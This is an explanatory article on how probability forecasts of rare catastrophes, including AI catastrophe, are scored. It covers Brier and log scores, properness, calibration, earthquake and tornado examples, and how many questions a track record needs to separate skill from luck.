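# Scoring and training forecasters of rare catastrophic events, including AI catastrophe

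## How is a probability forecast scored, and why are catastrophes hard to score?

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, as a number from 0 to 1 or as a percentage. A forecaster might put the chance of rain tomorrow at 70%, the chance that a government falls this year at 15%, and the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) causes human extinction this century at 0.1%. To check a forecast, someone has to turn the event into a question with a definite answer, wait, and then resolve the question, or settle it as yes or no. A formula called a scoring rule then converts the stated probability and the outcome into points or a penalty. Over enough questions, the average score shows who forecasts well.

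This procedure works well for rain, but it is hard to apply to catastrophes because they are so rare that there are few outcomes to average. Many questions about catastrophes will also stay open for decades, and the worst catastrophes would leave nobody to score the forecasts.

### Why percentage correct fails

The simplest way to mark forecasters is to count how often they were right. Tornadoes supplied the classic demonstration that this goes wrong for rare events. In the spring of 1884 Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast, usually twice a day, whether conditions in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States favoured tornadoes. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, a history of the episode, pools the results:

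| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803 (96.6%). Two months after he published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that someone who forecast "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time, but would have missed all 51 tornadoes. Finley correctly forecast 28 of them, with 72 false alarms. Gilbert traced the "serious fallacy" to the assumption that forecasting a tornado and forecasting no tornado are equally hard, when a forecast of "no tornado" is nearly always right.

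(Even resolving the questions took some care. Finley counted a tornado only if the path of a funnel cloud lay clearly inside the district during the hours of the forecast. He had more than 800 reporting stations and admitted that they could not cover the territory, so a few of the 2,680 quiet cases may hide a tornado that nobody reported.)

Other measures followed within months. Gilbert subtracted the hits that a random guesser could expect, and gave Finley 0.216 out of a possible 1. The philosopher C. S. Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley had forecast, subtracted the share of tornado-free cases in which he had raised a false alarm, and got 0.523. A forecaster who always answers "no tornado" scores zero on either measure, which seems right. The same forecasts score 0.97, 0.52 or 0.22 depending on the formula, so choosing a formula means deciding much of what counts as success.

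Percentage correct has a further defect when forecasts are probabilities, because the scorer must choose a cut-off, normally 50%. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021) observe in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* that the score then depends only on which side of 50% the forecast falls. A forecaster who gives a catastrophe a 0.001% chance and one who gives it 40% therefore get the same score whatever happens.

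### The Brier score and the log score

The best-known remedy came from the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters into "playing the system", that is, into forecasting something other than what they expected because the score favoured it. Write q for the stated probability, and y for the outcome, with y = 1 if the event happens and y = 0 if it does not. Then:

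Brier score = (q − y)²

A forecast of a 70% chance of rain scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 on each. Brier's original version added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so its scores were exactly twice today's. His 1950 example uses ten actual forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. On today's scale, the forecaster averaged 0.095, while someone with no skill who said 30% each time would have averaged 0.21.

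The log score, which I. J. Good proposed in 1952, is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened:

Log score = ln q if the event happens, ln(1 − q) if it does not

For the same 70% forecast, the log score is ln 0.7 ≈ −0.36 if it rains and ln 0.3 ≈ −1.20 if it does not. Scores closer to zero are better. Many authors drop the minus sign and treat the result as a penalty. The Brier penalty can never exceed 1, whereas the log score has no lower limit, so the two behave very differently at small probabilities. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) note in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that two public forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open and Metaculus, use the Brier score and the log score respectively.

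### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, and strictly proper if any other report gives a worse expected score. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) trace the term "proper" to a 1968 paper by Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy, and the idea to I. J. Good.

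The proof for the Brier score takes one line of algebra. Let a forecaster believe that the event has probability p, and report q. The forecaster expects to pay (1 − q)² with probability p and q² with probability 1 − p, which comes to:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on the report. The squared term is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so only an honest report gets the best expected score.

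For the log score the forecaster expects p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). The slope of this expression as q changes is:

p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q) = (p − q) / (q(1 − q))

The slope is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above p, so the expected score is highest when the report equals the belief. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2012) derives both results in slightly different notation.

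Absolute error, |q − y|, looks just as reasonable and fails. Its expected value is:

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + (1 − 2p)q

This is a straight line in q that slopes upward when p is below one half and downward when p is above it, so the forecaster does best to report 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. For someone who believes a catastrophe has a 1% chance, reporting honestly nearly doubles the expected penalty, from 0.01 for a report of zero to 0.0198 for a report of 1%. Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, use the word "hedging" for any report that differs from what the forecaster believes, and show that absolute error (which they call the linear score) always rewards hedging to 0 or 1. This is a severe flaw for rare events, because forecasters who are mildly worried and forecasters who are nearly unconcerned would all report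 zero.

But properness guarantees only that forecasters expect to score best by reporting what they believe, and their beliefs may be badly wrong. Someone who thinks a coup has a 30% chance expects to score best by saying 30%, whatever the facts. More accurate forecasters score better only on average. *Proper Scoring Rules*, a set of teaching notes from 2026, illustrates this with two people who forecast a long run of similar events, where the one whose belief matches the true frequency ends up ahead. The guarantee also assumes that forecasters care only about their expected score. Nor does properness identify a single correct rule. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that two proper rules can rank a pair of imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data.

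### Calibration and discrimination

An average score reflects both calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how well stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a calibrated forecaster gives many events a 1% probability, about 1% of them happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

Finley's table shows how much a forecaster's calibration and discrimination can differ. Tornadoes occurred in 1.8% of his cases. Someone who forecast 1.8% every time would have been perfectly calibrated but would have had no discrimination, because stormy and calm afternoons would have received the same forecast. Finley did discriminate, since a tornado followed 28% of his warnings and only 0.9% of his all-clears. But if we read a warning as 100% and an all-clear as 0%, his calibration was very poor.

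Dimitriadis and colleagues split the average score into parts that correspond to these virtues:

average score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty here is the score of a constant forecast at the base rate, the overall frequency of the event. With Finley's warnings read as 100% and 0%, the Brier version of the sum is 0.0186 − 0.0025 + 0.0179 = 0.0339 after rounding. That is nearly twice as bad as the constant forecast. If he had said 28% and 0.9% instead, the miscalibration would vanish and his average would drop to 0.0153, which beats the constant forecast. His knowledge of the weather is the same in both cases, and only the numbers attached to it differ. (The 28% and the 0.9% come from hindsight, of course. Nobody had them in March 1884.)

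Low scores are therefore easy to get when the event is rare. An average of 0.0179 would be excellent on questions about elections, but it takes no skill on Finley's tornadoes. Jolliffe and Stephenson prove more generally that no proper score that averages over separate forecasts can give every unskilled constant forecast the same expected value. This means such scores have no fixed zero point for skill, and a raw average means little unless it is compared with what a simple rival forecast would have scored on the same questions.

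Calibration is hard to measure even for common events. The usual method sorts forecasts into groups of similar probability and compares the probabilities in each group with how often the event happened. Dimitriadis and colleagues found that sorting the same 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, into 9, 10 or 11 groups gave drastically different results.

### Who makes such forecasts

Superforecasters are people whom organisers selected for top accuracy in earlier tournaments on short-run questions. The label grew out of tournaments that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. One competing team, the Good Judgment Project, gathered over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) reports that the project's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of an official control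 group, rival research teams, and a prediction market of analysts with access to classified information. Tetlock and Mellers led the project, so they are describing their own team's success, but IARPA oversaw the data and the scoring.

Domain experts know a subject such as viruses, warheads or machine learning, but often have no record of scored forecasts. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 superforecasters and domain experts worked on long-term risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute describes the tournament in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Prediction platforms such as Metaculus pool forecasts from many people. In prediction markets, traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a probability.

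Language models have also been used as forecasters since about 2024. *Foresight Arena* (2026) cites a 2024 system by Halawi and colleagues that searched the news, reasoned over it and came close to the accuracy of a human crowd. On ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of questions, superforecasters then averaged a Brier score of 0.096 and the general public 0.121, while the best models scored about 0.122 with some help from the crowd's forecasts. That gap has since closed or nearly closed. In July 2026 the institute said in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were probably level with superforecasters. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the IARPA project, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human baseline dates from a single round in 2024. A live comparison on Metaculus supports the institute's conclusion. *FutureEval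 Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, which is far too little to tell from chance.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions very different from "will there be a catastrophe?". The IARPA organisers wanted rapid feedback, so they picked questions that would resolve soon, about events that experts considered 10% to 90% likely. They left out questions such as whether a nuclear war would kill more than 100 million people tomorrow, because virtually everyone would get them right. In a reply to an attack on the programme by the risk theorist Nassim Taleb and others, Tetlock and colleagues concede that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit of their methods to shrink toward zero as events get rarer. They add that nobody knew how rare events had to be before the benefit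 disappeared.

### Three kinds of rare event

How much this matters depends on the event. Some rare events recur, and their outcomes become known. A given stretch of fault may go a century or more without a large earthquake, but the world has several every year, so a forecaster can give small probabilities for many regions and years and then count the earthquakes that occur. Finley's tornadoes also recur in this way. Scoring such forecasts takes time and a lot of data, but it is possible in principle.

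A forecast of nuclear war by 2050 is hard to score because it concerns a one-off event and, unless war comes sooner, can't be resolved until 2050. A "no" would then do little to separate a forecaster who said 2% from one who said 20%, since both thought "no" was the likelier answer. Asking about 2030 and 2040 as well adds less information than it seems to, because the answers are correlated. Tetlock and colleagues describe the sceptics' argument that it might take centuries to learn who is well calibrated about such events, and that even then the evidence would come from one run of history. That single history can't show how lucky the world has been to avoid a third world war so far.

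Human extinction may leave nobody to score the forecasts. Waiting longer does not help, because forecasters can only ever be scored on the outcome "no", which distorts their incentive to report honest probabilities even under a strictly proper scoring rule. Forecasts of AI catastrophe can face either this problem or a long wait for an outcome. If people survived the disaster, someone could eventually check who had given it 0.1% and who had given it 10%.

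## How do the Brier and log scores treat small probabilities?

The Brier score and the log score are both strictly proper, so under either one a forecaster who believes a catastrophe has a 0.1% chance gets the best expected score by reporting 0.1%. But they differ greatly in how much they penalize other answers. If a score barely penalizes a careless answer of 1%, few forecasters will take the time to work out whether the answer should have been 0.1%.

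### What a wrong probability costs

The excess loss is the average penalty for reporting q when the true probability is p, beyond the penalty for reporting p. The expected Brier penalty, as the proof of properness showed, is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). An honest report leaves only the second term, so:

Brier excess loss = (p − q)²

For the log score, drop the minus sign and treat the result as a penalty. Reporting q costs −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q) on average, and reporting p costs −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). Subtracting the second from the first gives:

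Log excess loss = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which information theorists use to measure how far one probability distribution lies from another. Some worked values:

| True probability | Report | Brier excess loss | Log excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.0141 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.000081 | 0.0067 |
| 1% | 1.9% | 0.000081 | 0.0026 |
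| 1% | 10% | 0.0081 | 0.0713 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.01 | 0.0204 |

The two scores have different units, so values are comparable only within a column. The Brier score penalizes forecasting 0.1% for a 1% risk less than a hundredth as much as forecasting 60% for heads on a fair coin. Under the log score, the first error is penalized about two thirds as much as the second.

Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a probability of 0.1%, another gives it 1%, and it happens. Their Brier penalties are 0.998 and 0.980. Both are close to the maximum of 1, so the second forecaster gets almost no credit for giving the event ten times the probability. The log score separates them more, with penalties of 6.91 and 4.61.

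Machete proves that the Brier score penalizes two errors of equal size in opposite directions equally, while the log score always gives the less certain forecast a better score. In the first and third rows, for example, 0.1% and 1.9% are equally far from 1%, but the log penalty for the understatement is over five times as large. People therefore often describe the log score as harsher on underestimates. This is true when errors are measured in percentage points, but not when they are measured as ratios. If the true probability is 1%, the log penalty for saying 10% is five times the penalty for saying 0.1%.

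For small probabilities, if a forecaster reports k times the true probability p, the excess loss is about p²(k − 1)² under the Brier score and p(k − 1 − ln k) under the log score. So when a risk becomes ten times rarer, the penalty for misjudging it by a given factor falls a hundredfold under the Brier score and tenfold under the log score. Even under the log score, understating a one-in-a-million risk tenfold gives an excess loss of only 0.0000014.

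### Every proper rule is a set of weights

A more general result shows what a scorer is choosing by picking one rule over the other. Suppose an official orders an expensive precaution whenever the forecast probability of disaster, p, exceeds some threshold t. Let a false alarm carry a loss of t and a missed disaster a loss of 1 − t. The expected loss is t(1 − p) from acting and (1 − t)p from doing nothing, so acting is better exactly when p is above t, which makes t the right threshold. An official who thinks a missed disaster is about 330 times as bad as a false alarm has a threshold of 0.3%. That official would order the precaution at a forecast of 1% but not at 0.1%, and would order it at both 50% and 60%.

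A forecast that lands on the wrong side of t costs the official |t − p| more, on average, than the true probability would have. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, set out a theorem, which they credit to a 1989 paper by Schervish, that every proper scoring rule for yes/no questions is a weighted mixture of such costs over all possible thresholds (technical conditions aside). On the scale used here:

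Excess loss = ∫ weight(t) × |t − p| dt, over the thresholds between p and q

The Brier score gives every threshold a weight of 2. The log score gives a threshold t a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)), which is 4 at 50%, 101 at 1% and 1,001 at 0.1%. Percentage correct puts all its weight on the 50% threshold. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces the idea to a 1966 paper by Shuford and colleagues, and loosely compares the result to how a Fourier transform breaks a signal into simple waves.

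The Brier score suits a forecast whose users are equally likely to have any threshold for acting. Less than 1% of its weight falls on thresholds between 0.1% and 1%, whereas the log score gives that range as much weight as the range from 50% to 91%. People who act on forecasts of catastrophe mostly have low thresholds, because missing a catastrophe is so much worse than preparing for one that never comes. Most of the Brier score's weight therefore falls on thresholds higher than theirs.

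A scorer can also create other rules by choosing how much weight to give each probability threshold. Any non-negative weights give a proper rule, and weights that are positive almost everywhere give a strictly proper one. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) does this for medical risk models, replacing the Brier score's constant weight with a lopsided one that reflects which thresholds matter in the clinic. The Brier and log scores both belong to an adjustable family of weightings called the beta family. Dimitriadis and colleagues suggest plotting each forecaster's average loss at every threshold before choosing any weights. If one forecaster's curve is lower throughout, that forecaster wins under every proper rule.

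### Skill that the Brier score barely rewards

In *The problem with the Brier score*, Jewson (2004) argues that forecasters should stop using the Brier score altogether. He considers an event with a true probability of 1 in 1,000. One forecaster says it is impossible and another says its probability is 1 in 400. Most people would call the second forecast a decent attempt and the first a failure, but the first has the better expected Brier score because 0 is closer to 0.001 than 0.0025 is.

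For any event with a true probability below one half, a forecast of zero also has a better expected Brier score than any forecast above twice the true probability. In *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2022) use a true probability of 0.1% as an example because it is comparable to the estimated chance, in the days before the L'Aquila earthquake in Italy, of an event above magnitude 5.5 in the area where it struck. If the true probability was 0.1%, a seismologist who forecast 0.25% would have a worse expected Brier score than one who forecast zero.

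Jewson's example concerns a single question, but tournaments and benchmarks average scores over many questions, so skill at rare events can be outweighed by skill at common ones. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine 50 questions with a 50% base rate and 50 with a 5% base rate. One forecaster predicts the rare events perfectly and says 50% on the rest, for an average Brier score of 0.125. Another knows only the base rate for the rare events, but cuts the average score on the 50% questions from 0.25 to 0.15. The second forecaster's overall average is about 0.1, which is better because lower Brier scores are better. Paleka and colleagues conclude that no amount of skill at very rare events can make up for weakness in telling 40% events from 60% events.

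For events with a 5% base rate, that goes too far. Take a set of questions of which half have a true probability of 40% and half 60%. Someone who can tell them apart gains only 0.01 a question over someone who says 50% every time. (The winner in the example gains 0.1, which takes a good deal more skill.) Perfect foresight about an event with base rate b saves b(1 − b), the whole expected penalty of a forecaster who states the base rate. For a 5% event that is 0.0475. The gain drops below 0.01 once the base rate is under about 1%:

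| Skill | Brier gain per question | Log gain per question |
|---|---|---|
| Telling 40% events from 60% events | 0.0100 | 0.020 |
| Perfect foresight about 5% events | 0.0475 | 0.199 |
| Perfect foresight about 1% events | 0.0099 | 0.056 |
| Perfect foresight about 0.1% events | 0.0010 | 0.008 |

So the claim holds for most of the probabilities that people give to global catastrophes. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who knew which 0.1% events would happen would gain only a tenth as much as one who was modestly better than chance at predicting close elections. The log score helps, but it only lowers the probability at which the two would gain equally from about 1% to about 0.3%. Averaging scores across catastrophe questions and ordinary ones is a bad idea under either rule.

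Paleka and colleagues, warning against judging forecasters by calibration alone, give a more realistic example than perfect foresight. In a conclave of 100 cardinals, forecasters estimate each man's chance of becoming pope. A lazy forecaster says 1% for everyone. A better informed one gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. The better information lowers the average Brier score from 0.0099 to 0.0085 and the average log penalty from 0.056 to 0.032. The Brier improvement is about a seventh of the improvement from telling 40% from 60%, while the log improvement is slightly larger than the one from that skill.

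### The dispute over the log score

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend that tournaments on existential risk switch to log-based rules. They argue that the log score responds more to differences among low probabilities, and that its incentives better fit a field where the priority is to avoid certain mistakes. *Probabilistic forecasts of extreme heatwaves using convolutional neural networks* (2022) also uses a version of the log score, partly because it is sensitive to small probabilities and partly because it matches the quantity the networks are trained to minimise.

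Other defenders of the log score argue from first principles. Benedetti (2010), in *Scoring Rules for Forecast Verification*, shows that the log score is the only measure that meets three requirements: scores for separate forecasts add up, the rule is strictly proper, and the score depends only on the probability given to the outcome that happened, a property called locality. McCutcheon, in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, simplifies an older proof that the log score is the only proper local rule by removing the assumption that the rule is smooth.

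This argument is weaker for yes/no questions about catastrophe, because the Brier score is also local on those questions. It equals (1 − r)², where r is the probability given to whatever happened. In *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, Bickel (2007) notes that the uniqueness theorem needs more than two possible outcomes, and that the log and Brier scores rank forecasters identically on any single yes/no question. Locality matters when a question has more outcomes, such as no catastrophe, a catastrophe with survivors, and extinction. If two forecasters both gave 90% to "no catastrophe" but divided the other 10% differently, and no catastrophe occurred, they would get the same log score but different Brier scores.

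A better argument, which Jewson and Bickel both make in some form, is that a forecaster's total log score has a direct meaning. If the questions are independent, it is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster assigned to the entire record of outcomes. The difference between two forecasters' totals therefore shows how strongly the record favours one over the other. If a catastrophe happens after one person said 1% and another said 0.1%, the first gains ln 10 ≈ 2.30 on the second, because the event favours the first by a factor of ten. The difference of 0.018 between their Brier scores can't be interpreted this way.

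In a 1998 paper quoted by Dimitriadis and colleagues, the economist Reinhard Selten found it unacceptable that the log score treats small differences between small probabilities as very serious and makes it "an unforgivable sin" to give zero probability to something that is merely very unlikely. Selten wanted a neutral rule. Under such a rule, as Bickel describes it, the excess loss for reporting q when the truth is p equals the excess loss for reporting p when the truth is q. If two people hold rival views, the penalty for being wrong is then the same whichever of them is right. The Brier score is neutral, as the first two rows of the excess-loss table show, and Selten proved that no other rule is.

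Selten's objection is stronger for ordinary questions than for extinction. With about 8 billion people alive, raising the chance of extinction from 0.1% to 1% raises expected deaths from 8 million to 80 million, and a scoring rule for such forecasts should give that difference substantial weight. But the objection is reasonable for still smaller probabilities. Hardly anyone could defend a choice between one in a million and one in a billion, yet if the event happens, the log score penalizes the forecaster who chose the smaller number by an extra 6.9, far more than most forecasters could gain on each other over dozens of ordinary questions. The event is so improbable that the expected penalty is negligible, but a tournament runs only once, and a single surprise can decide its ranking. Serafini and colleagues mention the same complaint about likelihood-based tests of earthquake forecasts, whose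 results a few observations can dominate.

Some people would go further than the log score and deliberately penalize underestimates of existential risk more than overestimates. Karger and colleagues report this view but reject it, because they want the tournament to produce unbiased forecasts and policymakers to decide how much worse it is to miss a catastrophe than to prepare for one needlessly. They describe proper rules as treating underestimates and overestimates symmetrically, which is true of the Brier score but not of the log score. The log score is asymmetric, as the table shows, but it is still proper because forecasters can't improve their expected score by reporting a probability they don't believe.

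### Zeros, caps and mistaken resolutions

If a forecaster says 0% and the event happens, the log penalty is infinite. Karger and colleagues point out that the forecaster's average then stays infinite, however good their later forecasts are. Under the Brier score, the forecaster loses at most one point on any question and can recover.

Dimitriadis and colleagues discuss a comparison of day-ahead solar flare forecasts for 2016 and 2017. On the Brier score, the Korean Space Weather Agency averaged 0.184, slightly better than Trinity College Dublin's 0.193. On the log score, Dublin averaged 0.587, while the Korean agency's average was infinite because it had at least once given zero probability to an outcome that then occurred. Its average would have been infinite however good or bad its other forecasts were.

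Platforms that use the log score commonly set a minimum and maximum forecast to avoid infinite penalties. With a floor of 1% the worst possible penalty is 4.6, and with a floor of 0.1% it is 6.9. But under a 1% floor, someone who thinks a catastrophe has a 0.5% chance and someone who thinks it has a 0.0001% chance both do best to report 1%. The cap therefore removes the distinctions below the floor that make the log score attractive for rare events, and anyone who later reads those forecasts as honest beliefs will overestimate the risk.

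Mistakes in resolving questions have a similar effect without any cap. Paleka and colleagues show that when resolutions are sometimes wrong, keeping forecasts away from 0 and 1 can give a better log score than reporting the true probability. Suppose an event has a 0.1% chance and 1% of all questions resolve the wrong way. The question then has about a 1.1% chance of resolving "yes", nearly all of it from error, and a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting 1.1%. Reporting 0.1% instead worsens the expected log score by about 0.016 a question, which is more than the loss from the tenfold understatement in the first row of the table. Under the Brier score, the difference is only 0.0001. An error rate of 1% is realistic. Paleka and colleagues cite rates of 1% to 5% for questions that an AI system resolved by searching the web, along with several mistaken or disputed resolutions on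 the prediction market Polymarket.

### A test on earthquakes

Earthquake forecasters have had to choose among scoring rules for events this rare. They divide a region into a grid, state the probability of at least one earthquake in each cell, and score the forecasts when the period ends. Some used the parimutuel gambling score, which treats each forecast as a bet against the average of all the forecasts. If an earthquake occurs, a forecaster who gave it probability p₁ earns p₁/m − 1, where m is the average forecast. If none occurs, the forecaster earns (1 − p₁)/(1 − m) − 1. The forecasters' rewards always add up to zero. The rule appealed to them because they could skip cells and nobody had to choose a reference model.

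Serafini and colleagues prove that this score is improper whenever three or more forecasts compete. Suppose the true probability of an earthquake is 0.1% and the three forecasts are 0%, 0.1% and 0.5%, which average 0.2%. The expected reward is 0.0010 for the 0% forecast and only 0.0005 for the correct one. A forecaster does best by going as low as possible when the average is too high and by overshooting when it is too low. The score is proper with only two forecasts competing, but the bias returns if each model is scored separately against a common reference. Before this proof, researchers had already used the score to evaluate global and Italian forecasts, and as one of three scores for weighting the models behind Italy's new seismic hazard map.

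They then tested how often each rule picks out the right forecast. They took 10,000 cells, each with a true earthquake probability of 0.1%, and compared the correct forecast with one that was three times too low. They counted a rule as expressing a preference only when a confidence interval for the score difference excluded zero:

| Rule | Correct forecast preferred | Wrong forecast preferred | No preference |
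|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 21% | 0.05% | 79% |
| Log score | 30% | 0.05% | 70% |
| Gambling score, against a reference of 0.5% | 0% | 33% | 67% |

The gambling score never picked the correct forecast and picked the wrong one a third of the time. The log score did better than the Brier score, but its advantage is smaller than the percentages suggest. When every cell has the same probability, the number of earthquakes is the only part of the data that affects either score. The Brier score favours the higher forecast when there are more than 12 earthquakes, and the log score does when there are more than 11. When the lower forecast was correct, both scores identified it equally often, about 15% of the time.

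The Brier and log scores differed more in how they ranked errors when tested on a realistic forecast for Italy, in which the probability varies over 8,993 cells. A forecast a thousand times too low had a better expected Brier score than one four times too high, but a worse expected log score. Serafini and colleagues would choose the score to suit the purpose. They lean towards the log score for alarm systems, where overconfidence can lead to deaths, and think the Brier score may suit tasks such as weighting the members of a combined model, where one bad miss should not eliminate a member.

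The Brier and log scores were both inconclusive most of the time, even though one forecast was too low by a factor of three and there were 10,000 cells to compare. Only about ten of those cells were expected to have an earthquake, and changing the scoring rule cannot increase that number.

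## What can a track record show about rare events?

We can judge a forecaster by their track record only if it contains enough outcomes to tell skill from luck. For rare events, the record must be very long because, as in the earthquake test, nearly all the information comes from the few occasions when the event happens.

### How many questions it takes

To compare two forecasters, subtract one's score from the other's on every question. Let d be the expected difference and s its standard deviation, which measures how much the difference varies from question to question. Over n independent questions, the average difference has a standard error of s/√n. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster’s Dilemma*, describe a common test, due to Diebold and Mariano, that divides the average difference by its standard error. If two forecasters are equally good, a result beyond 2 in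 either direction comes up only about 5% of the time. The expected difference reaches two standard errors when:

n = (2s/d)²

Suppose every event has a true probability of 1%, and one forecaster says 1% while the other says 0.1%. Under the log score, the 1% forecaster gains 2.303 on the other when an event happens and loses 0.009 when it does not. Then:

d = 0.01 × 2.303 − 0.99 × 0.009 ≈ 0.0141

s = (2.303 + 0.009) × √(0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 0.230

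This gives roughly 1,100 questions. For the Brier score, d is 0.000081 and s is 0.00179, which gives about 1,950. The same method gives these rounded figures for other cases:

| True probability (and one forecast) | Rival forecast | Questions needed, log | Questions needed, Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 400 | 400 |
| 10% | 1% | 100 | 180 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1,100 | 1,950 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 5,100 | 6,300 |
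| 0.1% | 0.01% | 10,800 | 19,700 |

A track record must include about 10 events under the log score, or nearly 20 under the Brier score, to show that a forecaster understates a risk tenfold, however rare the event is. A catastrophe with a 0.1% chance each year would take about 10,000 years to happen ten times.

The log score needs fewer questions here because it puts the 1% forecaster ahead if the event happens more than 0.39% of the time, while the Brier score's threshold is 0.55%. The record has to be long enough to show that the true rate is above the threshold, and a rate of 1% is easier to distinguish from 0.39% than from 0.55%.

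These numbers are rough. With 1,100 questions, the better forecaster leads by at least two standard errors only about half the time, and raising that chance to 80% takes about twice as many questions. The formula also assumes that the average score follows a bell curve, but the score depends on only about eleven events, give or take three. If the 0.1% forecaster is the correct one, the formula gives a requirement of only about 200 questions under the Brier score. Most records of that length would contain no events, but so would 13% of them if the true probability were 1%.

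Someone who assumes that one of the two forecasts is exactly right can choose between them sooner, because the difference in total log score then measures the strength of the evidence. Three events in 500 questions would favour 1% over 0.1% by about 11 to 1. But this is a strong assumption, because both forecasters may be far off.

A test needs more questions when their outcomes are correlated. Suppose the questions come in groups of 20 and the score differences within a group have a correlation of 0.1. The variance of the average then rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the test needs about 3,100 questions instead of 1,100. Paleka and colleagues point out that a single US presidential election can drive the answers to many questions about the following year, and that a shock like COVID-19 can affect nearly all of them. They recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods,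 with a new forecast date for each. This is hard for global catastrophes, because a thousand questions about nuclear risk in one decade may all depend on the same crisis.

### Why good calibration says little

Paleka and colleagues conclude that calibration can penalize useful forecasts. In the conclave example, the lazy forecaster who gave each of the 100 cardinals a 1% chance was perfectly calibrated, because exactly one of them became pope. The better informed forecaster, who gave each of five front-runners a 10% chance, was not perfectly calibrated, because one of the five won, or 20%, and none of the other 95 did.

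The split of the Brier score into miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty shows what calibration leaves out:

| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy | 0 | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| Better informed | 0.0005 | 0.0019 | 0.0099 | 0.0085 |

The better informed forecaster loses a little on calibration and gains almost four times as much on discrimination. (The loss may also be an accident of having only one conclave. If the front-runners won half of all conclaves, 10% each would be the right forecast.)

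A forecaster could give 0.1% to every proposed catastrophe and be well calibrated without knowing which ones deserve the most attention. Even the calibration would be hard to confirm. If 1,000 independent forecasts of 0.1% all resolve "no", the forecaster may be calibrated, since this happens 37% of the time when the true probability is 0.1%. But it also happens 5% of the time when the true probability is 0.3%, and 90% of the time when it is 0.01%.

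### The forecaster's dilemma

The public mostly judges forecasters after a disaster. The L'Aquila earthquake of 2009 killed 309 people, and an Italian court later convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter over the lack of a warning, sentencing each to six years in prison. In 2015 Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists and upheld the official's reduced sentence of two years. A forecaster who had put the chance of a large earthquake that week at 0.1% would have looked terrible even if that estimate had been exactly right.

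If people examine forecasts only for the occasions when disaster struck, always predicting disaster is a winning strategy. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. For example, if evaluators drop every yes/no question that resolved "no", a forecaster who always says 100% gets a perfect score.

Their simulation shows that the same thing happens when forecasters predict a quantity. Each simulated outcome is the sum of a predictable part and an unpredictable part, with the unpredictable part contributing two thirds of the variance. The ideal forecaster knows the predictable part. An uninformed forecaster knows only the long-run distribution, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An alarmist knows as much as the ideal forecaster but adds 2.5 to every forecast. These are the average results over 10,000 outcomes, with lower numbers better throughout:

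| Forecaster | Error, all outcomes | Error, highest 5% | Log penalty, all outcomes | Log penalty, highest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.64 | 1.35 | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Uninformed | 0.80 | 2.04 | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Alarmist | 2.51 | 1.16 | 5.90 | 1.88 |

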